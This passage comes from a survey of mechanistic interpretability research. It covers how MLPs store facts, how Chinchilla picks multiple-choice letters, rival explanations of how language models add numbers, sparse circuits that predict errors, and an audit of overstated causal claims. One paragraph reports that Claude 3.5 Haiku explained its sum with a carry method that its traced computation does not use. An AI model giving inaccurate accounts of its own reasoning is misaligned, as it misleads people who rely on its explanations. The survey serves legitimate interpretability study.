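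Other researchers have instead built MLP layers that store facts by design. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a simple encoder–decoder mechanism whose number of facts per parameter grows as fast as information theory permits. It presents building such layers as a way to find principles that are hard to extract from trained weights. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives an explicit formula for such layers. Inside a transformer, they needed 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions to store the same number of facts, and swapping one of these layers for another changed which facts the transformer recalled.

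Every step of a constructed layer is known, so these results show that an MLP layer can store facts efficiently in an understandable way. They do not show that training produces the same mechanism. Even if a trained layer stored facts at the same rate, it could use a very different mechanism.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Choosing the letter of a multiple-choice answer looks more like an algorithm than a lookup, so it should be easier to explain. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied it in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each, using questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering school and professional subjects. They asked how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, A, B, C or D, and did not study how it identifies the right answer.

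Smaller versions of Chinchilla cannot do this. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers scored the answers' text instead. The full model scored 68% and 65%.

**Finding the heads.** Apart from a final rescaling, the model's logits are the sum of what all components write at the last token. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore calculate each component's direct effect without an intervention:

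net effect = (contribution to the right letter) − (average contribution to A, B, C and D)

A head that adds 3 to the right letter's logit and 1 to each of the other three has a net effect of 1.5, because the mean across the four letters, also 1.5, is subtracted from 3. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the positive effects. When the researchers patched all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the source question. The effects of patching each component separately only loosely matched the direct effects. The researchers could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had a much smaller total effect.

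They then sorted the heads by attention pattern. Some heads attend to all four letters about equally, and others attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is. The "correct letter" heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. One of them, head 40.62, had the largest direct effect of any head.

Each letter in the prompt comes before its answer text, and a token cannot receive information from later tokens, so the token "B" cannot contain anything about answer B. "Content gatherer" heads, especially head 24.18, attend to the right answer's text and move information about it to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

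**Compressing queries and keys.** A head's attention to a token depends on the dot product of a query q and a key k. Lieberum and colleagues collected the queries at the last token and the keys at the four letters for 1,024 prompts, and split each vector into its average and a remainder:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

Only the last term carried significant information about which letter was right. They then applied singular value decomposition to the remainders to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. Three directions captured about 65% to 80% of the variance. Patching in attention computed from only these three directions worked as well as patching in attention computed from the full queries and keys.

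In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each right answer point towards the matching corner. Any four points can be described in three dimensions relative to their average, so we would expect any code with one vector per letter to use about three. The compression shows that the heads need little information beyond which of the four options is right, but it doesn't show whether B's corner, for example, stands for "second item in the list", "the letter B" or both.

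**Changing the labels.** Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the dimensions encode "Nth item in an enumeration". If so, the compressed queries and keys should still work when the options have other labels:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks; introduction removed | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | Only a third to a half of the loss recovered |
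| 1, 2, 3, 4 | The model does the task badly, and the correct letter heads seem not to contribute |

For random letters, the queries and keys of head 40.62 still pointed in roughly the same directions as for A to D, but they were shorter. The shared directions are evidence for a general list feature, and the drop in performance suggests that the heads also rely on the particular letters. Alternatively, the list feature may be weaker for sequences like O, E, B, P, which are rare in training data. Plain position in the text is an unlikely explanation, because the patches worked between prompts of different lengths.

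Lieberum and colleagues summarised the heads as a short program with variables for the item's number, the correct item's number and the letter to copy. They say these variable names are only approximately correct. The program would treat options labelled 1, 2, C and D like any others, whereas the real heads might not, and the code can't easily represent such differences. They conclude that a program may be enough to describe the whole circuit roughly, but predicting a head's behaviour in detail probably requires the underlying linear algebra.

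Lieberum and colleagues showed that, for ordinary A-to-D questions, the correct letter heads find the right option's label and copy it. They only partly explained what these heads' queries and keys represent. Why the whole model gets the questions right remains open, because they did not study how it recognises the right answer, and several connections in their circuit diagram are still hypotheses.

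## Arithmetic in language models, where one location has several explanations

Several groups have traced how language models add two numbers. They largely agree on which layers do the addition but disagree about what those layers compute.

### Where the answer appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used a form of activation patching that they call causal mediation analysis. They worked mainly with GPT-J and checked their findings on three other models. They patched one layer at one token at a time between two questions that differed only in their numbers. With r as the answer to the question that supplied the activation and r′ as the answer to the question that received it, they measured

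effect = ½ × [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

where P is the probability before the patch and P* the probability after it. If a patch raises the probability of r from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of r′ from 0.6 to 0.3, the two terms are 4 and 1, and the effect is 2.5.

The effect was large in the first MLP layer at the two numbers, in attention layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and in the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. This suggests that attention moves the numbers to the last token, where MLP layers compute the answer.

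But a late MLP layer could also matter because its output still carries the two numbers. To check, Stolfo and colleagues patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the MLP layers around layer 20 dropped sharply, and layers 14 to 18 now had the largest effect among the MLP layers. The pattern for the attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP outputs therefore carry the answer, and the attention outputs carry the operands.

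Later studies found similar boundaries. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that MLP layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J mostly read the two operands and that later ones mostly read their sum. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that linear classifiers trained on the activations of Llama 3 8B could recover the answer accurately only at the last token, from layer 16 onwards.

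Any correct method of addition would pass the same-answer control, because it would turn the operands into an answer somewhere in the network. The control therefore cannot distinguish between the following explanations of how GPT-J and similar models add 36 and 59 to get 95.

### Many simple rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers, with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations. In the middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

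They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands and checked which numbers its output promotes. One neuron, for example, fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond to only one operand and write information for later layers. The researchers listed such rules, including ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They gave a neuron a rule's label if its top-activating prompts overlapped sufficiently with those the rule covers. This method labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation.

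"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" describes the mechanism language models use for arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". For 36 + 59, suppose some neurons promote every number from 90 to 99, others every multiple of 5, and others every odd number. Only 95 gets support from all three groups, although no neuron has computed the sum.

To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons labelled with a given rule. Accuracy on prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. They also took each prompt separately and removed neurons whose rules cover it. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

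These removals are better evidence for the labels than the 0.96, because the labels determine which neurons to remove. They show that a neuron matters on the kind of prompt that activates it, but not what calculation makes it fire on those prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that they defined the rule types from patterns people can recognise.

The account also only partly explains the models' mistakes. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, they found more rule neurons associated with the incorrect ones, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

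### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which GPT-J gets right 80.5% of the time, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They modelled the residual stream at the token for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C × [ a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]

where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The first entry places the number along a line, and each value of T places it on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line and one circle together trace a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

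At the best layer, patching the fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the real activation raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The nine directions along which the activations vary most, which have as many parameters as the helix, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses a helical representation for addition. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the nine directions did better than the helix, so the model may also use other structure.

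The next claim is about the operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use the Clock algorithm known from modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. For 36 + 59, the angles on the four circles would add up like this:

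| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

On the largest circle, 95 has its own position, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away. The three smaller circles separate 95 clearly from 94 and 96, but 85 and 95 have the same position on all three.

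The evidence for this operation is less direct. At some layers, a helix for a + b describes the last token's activations better than the 27 directions of greatest variation do. The researchers also selected the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons and replaced their inputs with formulas made of waves in a, b and a + b. This kept about 75% of the performance with the real inputs. They say they don't know exactly how the MLP layers turn two helices into a third. They suspect the layers use a trigonometric identity but could not isolate it.

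That missing step is what would make the algorithm a Clock. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza algorithm also ends with the sum as a position on a circle, and a large enough collection of rules could produce one too. The helix for a + b therefore shows the form of the result but not how the model computes it. The helix also had less effect on the output in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### A rough size and a last digit

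In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, processes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They trained a replacement for the model's MLP neurons, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features influence one another on a single prompt. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the features in that model and observing the effect.

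In the graph for 36 + 59, the work splits into two routes:

- On the rough route, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- On the exact route, features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough route doesn't have to be precise, because the next candidates, 85 and 105, are far enough away.

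The lookup feature was also active in an unexpected place, just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model has to do the same sum to predict the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this change is what the lookup account implies, and it is evidence about the feature's role as well as its relevance.

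However, the evidence comes from a few selected prompts. The researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same kinds of feature as before, with an approximate calculation instead of a carry.

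They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but training separately shapes the mechanism that does the adding. The model's explanation was partly right, because the exact route does combine 6 and 9. But someone who relied on it would look for a carry that plays no visible part in the traced computation.

Evidence for a carry in other models is also weak. Sutter and colleagues could align a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B only with a map that also fits absurd algorithms. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* notes that classifiers can detect carry information in activations, but that this doesn't show that the model uses it. The paper cites this uncertainty as a reason to doubt that the addition circuits found so far are unique and faithful.

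### Do the accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* divides earlier work into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) puts the helix in the first group and the rules in the second. Comparing 36 + 59 with 57 + 38, which is also 95, shows where the accounts differ:

| Account | What the two sums share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Many rules | Neurons that respond to the sum, such as those for multiples of 5 | Neurons that respond to one operand, such as those for an even first number |
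| Rotation | The operation and the final position on every circle | The starting positions |
| Two routes | Features for the rough sum and for sums that end in 5 | The lookup feature: 7 and 8 instead of 6 and 9 |

If the two-route account is right, disabling the part that combines 6 with 9 should cause errors on 36 + 59 but not on 57 + 38. If the model instead uses a rotation that works the same way for all numbers, it has no such part, and any damage to the rotation should affect both sums.

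This difference could disappear on closer inspection, because a neuron can read a helix and still behave like an entry in a lookup table. Suppose a neuron's input is

cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10)

The neuron's input is 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and at most 1.81 for any other pair of last digits. If the neuron fires only above 1.9, it responds to exactly that pair. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues labelled the neurons' activations, which come after the nonlinear step. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so they may have described some of the same neurons before and after that step.

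The two routes also resemble parts of the helix. The line and the largest circle give the approximate size of the sum, and the smaller circles give its last digit. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study with a similar division, in which MLP layers use slow waves to estimate the size and attention layers use fast waves for remainders. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

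Researchers still disagree about whether one general operation handles all sums. If it does, a description of that operation should predict the model's behaviour on sums nobody has examined. If the model instead relies on many separate rules, researchers would need to know which rules apply to each sum and how strongly they act.

Each account may also be right about a different model. Llama 3 8B reads a number up to 1,000 as a single token, while Gemma 2 9B reads it digit by digit and must somehow combine the digits. Even models that read whole numbers may process the digits separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position and supports this with interventions. For 36 + 59, one circuit would produce the 5 and another the 9, and neither would estimate the sum as near 92.

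### Newer studies

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama 3.1 8B adds hours, days and months, comes closest to joining the neuron and helix accounts within one model. To find the month seven months after August, Llama first adds 8 and 7 in base 10 to get 15, then converts 15 to 3, or March. It does not rotate around a circle of 12, as small networks trained on modular addition do. The paper traces the addition step to 28 neurons that write to waves of different periods. It studies only one model and does not claim that the mechanism exists in others.

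*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied the rule labels to three Llama 3 models, using the same problems written in symbols, words and code. The labels largely agreed across the three forms, though less so for division, which suggests that they are not specific to one way of writing a problem. Because the study used the same labelling method, it doesn't test the rules against the helix.

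Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, proposed another account, based on Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. This model writes its answer one digit at a time, starting from the left, so it has to anticipate the carry from digits it has not yet added. According to the researchers, the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

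Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, Φ is 15/10, or 1.5, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The researchers suggest that noise in the estimate of Φ sometimes pushes it across a whole number, which makes the digit wrong by one. The final layer's activations support this, since they change smoothly with Φ, and those for wrong answers lie between the clusters for neighbouring digits. But the model's output digit is nearly settled by the final layer, so the pattern is only weak evidence of how earlier layers estimate Φ.

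This account and the two-route account predict different errors. If a model uses a carry potential, it should get 36 + 53 wrong more often than 36 + 59, because Φ for 36 + 53 is 0.9, which is close to 1. If it uses two routes, a Φ close to 1 shouldn't make errors more likely, because the model goes wrong only when its rough estimate is off by more than about 5 or it gets the last digit wrong. Wen and colleagues studied different models and different kinds of sum from Lindsey and colleagues, so their results don't yet show which prediction holds for any one model.

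## Circuits judged by the errors they predict

The carry-potential and two-route accounts of addition both lead to right answers, but they imply that a model will get different sums wrong. Errors can help to judge other circuits in the same way. All correct methods agree on the inputs that a network handles well, but a shortcut fails on particular inputs, and researchers who understand the shortcut should be able to name some of them in advance. Faithfulness scores don't test this, because they compare a circuit with the network on the kind of prompt used to find the circuit. They also depend on the ablation method.

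Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI predicted a network's mistakes by reading one of its circuits (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They first had to get circuits small enough to read.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. This lets the network spread one concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few residual stream dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels.

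They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when they mean-ablated everything else. The parts of these circuits are single neurons, single entries of a head's query, key or value vectors, and single channels, all much finer than attention heads. Every connection is one nonzero weight.

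Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, at the same loss, than circuits in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Removing only the circuit from the intact sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect them to reach the level of the best models.

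### Closing a string

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of the mark.
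3. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The head's query is nearly the same everywhere. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant on all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

They claim this mechanism only for the prompts in their task. On ordinary code, the head's output is also close to zero outside strings. The nine connections don't explain this, because the head could still attend to the opening mark after the string has closed. Some of the other 32 connections to the same components may switch the signal off.

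### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to end a flat list with one closing bracket and a nested list with two, which form a single token. Its circuit works like this:

1. The embedding of an open bracket writes to three channels, which mark the token as an open bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 adds up the three channels. Its query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to all the tokens so far and writes the average to another channel.
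3. A head in layer 4 reads this average through its query. The head can also attend to a "sink", which lets it copy almost nothing. If the average is low, nearly all its attention goes to the sink. If the average is high enough, the head attends to the text and raises the score of the double closing bracket.

The researchers call the channel in step 2 "nesting depth", but the algorithm implies a more exact description:

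signal ≈ constant × (open brackets so far) / (tokens so far)

On short lists, this share tracks the depth well enough to give the right answer, but on other inputs it does not. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the head in layer 4 switches at a share of 0.15. The last column shows what a network would do if it counted open brackets instead.

| Input | Share of open brackets | Right ending | Ending based on the share | Ending based on a count |
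|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1/10 = 0.10 | single | single | single |
| Short nested list | 2/10 = 0.20 | double | double | double |
| Flat list after a comment with an open bracket | 2/12 = 0.17 | single | double | double |
| Long nested list | 2/40 = 0.05 | double | single | double |

Both predicted mistakes occurred. Gao and colleagues put a comment before a flat list. The comment read "Don't get distracted:" and ended with an open bracket, and the model closed the list with a double bracket. In tests on nested lists of up to about 70 elements, the signal in the depth channel weakened as the lists got longer, and the model eventually closed them with a single bracket. This happened in the whole model, so ablating the parts outside the circuit didn't cause it.

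The long lists are the more informative test, since the comment would also mislead a network that counts open brackets. However, a network might fail on long nested lists only because they are rare in its training data. Placing a long comment without brackets before a short nested list would help distinguish these explanations. If the network averages over all earlier tokens, this comment should also make it choose the single bracket.

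Dense models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too, so the circuit helped the researchers find a weakness in models whose circuits they had not studied. The dense models may not average over the context, though, because other mechanisms could produce the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues have some more direct evidence about dense models, but for other tasks. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between it and a dense model at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on a task about colons had a weaker effect.

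### What the circuits have not passed

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Activations with the same claimed meaning are interchangeable in some of their tasks but not all. In early experiments, even resampling only the irrelevant parts was a much harder test than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is still a reasonable test, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help.

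They also simplified the bracket circuit by hand. Attention in layer 3 mostly amplifies the depth signal, so they replaced its contribution to the depth channel with a multiple of layer 2's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting the contribution. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reports that, in similar models trained for the post, mistakes could also expose a bad circuit. One task used sentences like "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", where the right next word is "her". The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so two rules worked equally well: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second. The search often found only the second rule, which fails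 when both people have the same gender. The whole model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so these circuits predicted mistakes that the model doesn't make.

The same search found a circuit of about 30 parts for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A commenter explained that in a large network, a search can choose which parts to ablate so that their effects cancel in whatever way the task requires. The experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits than mean ablation. The results are evidence against the search method, and the researcher says they reveal little about training with sparse weights.

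A circuit's predictions may also fail to carry over to differently worded prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that models use different circuits for different templates of the same task. OpenAI's sparse models did so too. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

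Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, used mistakes that models already make. They divided each task's prompts by whether the whole model answers correctly, then measured two things:

- Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives.
- Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly. A different wrong answer doesn't count.

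The tasks were indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, predicting the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, and science questions and subtraction from the *MIB* benchmark. The science questions and subtraction used models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the indirect-object task, Zhang and colleagues compared the original circuit with circuits from three automated methods, using mean ablation:

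| Circuit | Size | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Automated circuit discovery | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, which ranks connections using gradients | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

When the network picks the wrong one of the two candidate names, the original circuit usually picks the right one. The circuit's faithfulness score of 0.956 does not reveal this difference, because GPT-2 small made only 884 mistakes on 100,000 prompts. A rule that always chose the right name would match the network's choice more than 99% of the time and reproduce none of its mistakes.

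The rarity of mistakes only partly explains why circuits reproduce them poorly. On difficult science questions, Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Models also tend to make mistakes when two answers have almost the same score, and a small difference between the circuit and the model can then change which answer is chosen. Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins. On difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's connections agreed with the model on 80.0% of its correct answers overall, but on only 46.7% of those with margins similar to the errors. Agreement on the errors was 54.9%, so the circuit was no worse at reproducing mistakes than at reproducing other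 close decisions. On the indirect-object task, the gap remained for the original circuit, which agreed with the model on 94.9% of correct answers and 14.8% of errors.

Not every circuit was worse at reproducing wrong answers than right ones. On the Python task, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the wrong answers and 65.6% of the right ones.

### Restoring the missing computations

Zhang and colleagues then searched for additional heads, each at a particular position in the sentence, that would make the original indirect-object circuit reproduce more mistakes without losing many right answers. The search added 63 head–position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Mistakes are rare, so these changes amount to 137 more reproduced mistakes and 106 fewer reproduced right answers.

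Similar random additions reached at most 41.3%. Adding a constant to the wrong name's score reached 20.4%, with the constant tuned to lose the same number of right answers. The 63 additions therefore contain information about which prompts the network gets wrong.

Two computations missing from the original circuit explain many of the 137 mistakes. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small chooses "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Information from the object and other context changes the S-inhibition heads' output, and the name movers then attend more to the wrong name. Patching only this change into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the mistakes. When the researchers replaced the information from the object with information from the word "snack", the extended circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-inhibition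 heads' outputs fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared, so those heads carry much of the object's effect. These results fit the earlier finding that GPT-2 small often fails when the object is "the keys", but they don't show which properties of an object matter.

The other computation starts with five heads in the first layer, including 0.1 and 0.10. In the original circuit, these two heads act at the second mention of the subject. Here they also act at the indirect object, where they change the keys that the name movers use to find the right name. Patching in the changed keys alone reproduced 35 of the mistakes.

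### How much a predicted error shows

Zhang and colleagues call reproducing errors a necessary but not sufficient test, and their experiments show why it isn't enough. They tried to improve the indirect-object circuits by filling the ablated parts with activations from prompts that the network gets wrong. This reproduced more mistakes, but shifting the scores towards the wrong name did at least as well. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, adding a separate fixed amount to each answer option's score raised error agreement on science questions from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement rose too. Such adjustments copy a model's preference for certain answers without explaining it.

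An explanation with the wrong steps can also match a network's outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network whose computation is known. Cross-layer transcoders replaced its several successive steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of replacement model to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

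Running the extended indirect-object circuit tests whether its list of heads is complete enough to reproduce the network's mistakes, but, like a faithfulness score, it doesn't test the heads' functional labels. The prediction about long lists does test the description of the bracket circuit, because "counts open brackets" and "averages them over the text" imply different answers. A predicted mistake is strong evidence for a description only if rival descriptions don't predict it too.

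Failure to predict mistakes is harder to interpret, because a sound account of a network's main method can miss errors that small, unrelated influences cause when two answers are nearly tied. Some networks also make too few mistakes for this test. Zhang and colleagues left out a task about comparing years because GPT-2 small reportedly makes no mistakes on it, and addition because the model made only seven. Researchers can instead damage the network and predict what will go wrong, as Zhong and colleagues did when they left a modular-addition network with only one circle.

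## How papers move from importance to function

A prediction about errors can show that a description of a component is wrong, but many papers describe what components do without testing such a prediction. For example, researchers remove an attention head and find that accuracy on a task falls. In the results section, they write that the head matters for the task, but in the abstract they write that it "performs" the task or belongs to "the circuit" for it. They have moved from a claim about importance to a claim about function without running another experiment.

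### Pearl's scale

To measure how often this happens, Joshi and colleagues used a three-rung scale that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal questions. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one.

| Rung | Question | Methods on this rung | Wording that makes a claim on this rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does A vary with B? | Probes, plots of attention weights | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
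| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Ablation, activation patching | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | For this input, would B have been different if A had been? | Causal scrubbing, tests that rule out other mechanisms | "encodes", "computes", "performs", "the circuit" |

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from a chat model's activations whether the model will refuse a request, that is evidence on rung 1. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence on rung 2. A rung 3 claim concerns a single run, for example that the model complied with a particular harmful request but would have refused if a certain activation had been different. Supporting such a claim requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same in that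 run.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. They rated each claim twice, once for the method behind it and once for its wording, and computed

gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

A paper that trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" a concept has a gap of two rungs (3 − 1). Of the 185 scored claims, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. The wording was therefore stronger than the method in 53.5% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The most common pattern was a patching experiment described with words like "performs" or "the circuit". The rate of overstatement was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain it. The rate averaged 64% in the 16 papers on circuit discovery and 35% in the seven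 applied papers.

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and made the main ratings, using definitions written by people. The team then checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, also rated all the claims with identical instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they agreed at 0.66 on the methods and 0.56 on the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. The share of claims rated as having a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, and Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% this time.

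The result also depends on how ordinary phrases are read. In the ratings, "may encode" counts as "encodes", and "the circuit" counts as a claim that no other circuit exists, though it may only mean the circuit that the researchers found. Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gap depends on these readings lowers the rate to 47%. The rating instructions put "encodes" on rung 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on rung 1, which would leave the probing paper with no gap.

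A finding can be correct even when the paper claims more than its methods support. One of the papers used to calibrate the ratings did this when it described a learned algorithm, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

A claim without a gap can also be wrong about function, because Pearl's scale concerns whether an outcome depends on a component, not which operation the component performs. In the XOR example, knowing what the output would have been after each possible patch still wouldn't distinguish a unit that holds a XOR b from one that holds 2a + b. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about the Eiffel Tower. If we know that, in one particular run, an activation from the Colosseum prompt would have changed the answer to "Rome", we have rung 3 evidence, but by their account this does not establish that the layer "encodes location".

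### Assumptions that papers leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state what must be true for their causal claims to follow from their experiments. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

- The circuit includes every route that influences the answer.
- The patch does not open a route that the network normally leaves inactive.
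- The score measures the behaviour that the claim is about.

A large patching effect does not test any of these. For example, patching Makelov and colleagues' direction in MLP layer 8 changed the logit difference through a pathway that is normally inactive.

Lin and Liu selected ten papers, and one person rated them. None of the papers had a section on the assumptions needed to support a causal claim, though six discussed them in part, and none included an experiment that could have refuted one of them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness or an ablation effect to support a causal claim without saying what the inference required. Three others used a score this way but added caveats. The remaining two clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and both were mainly about how interpretability methods fail.

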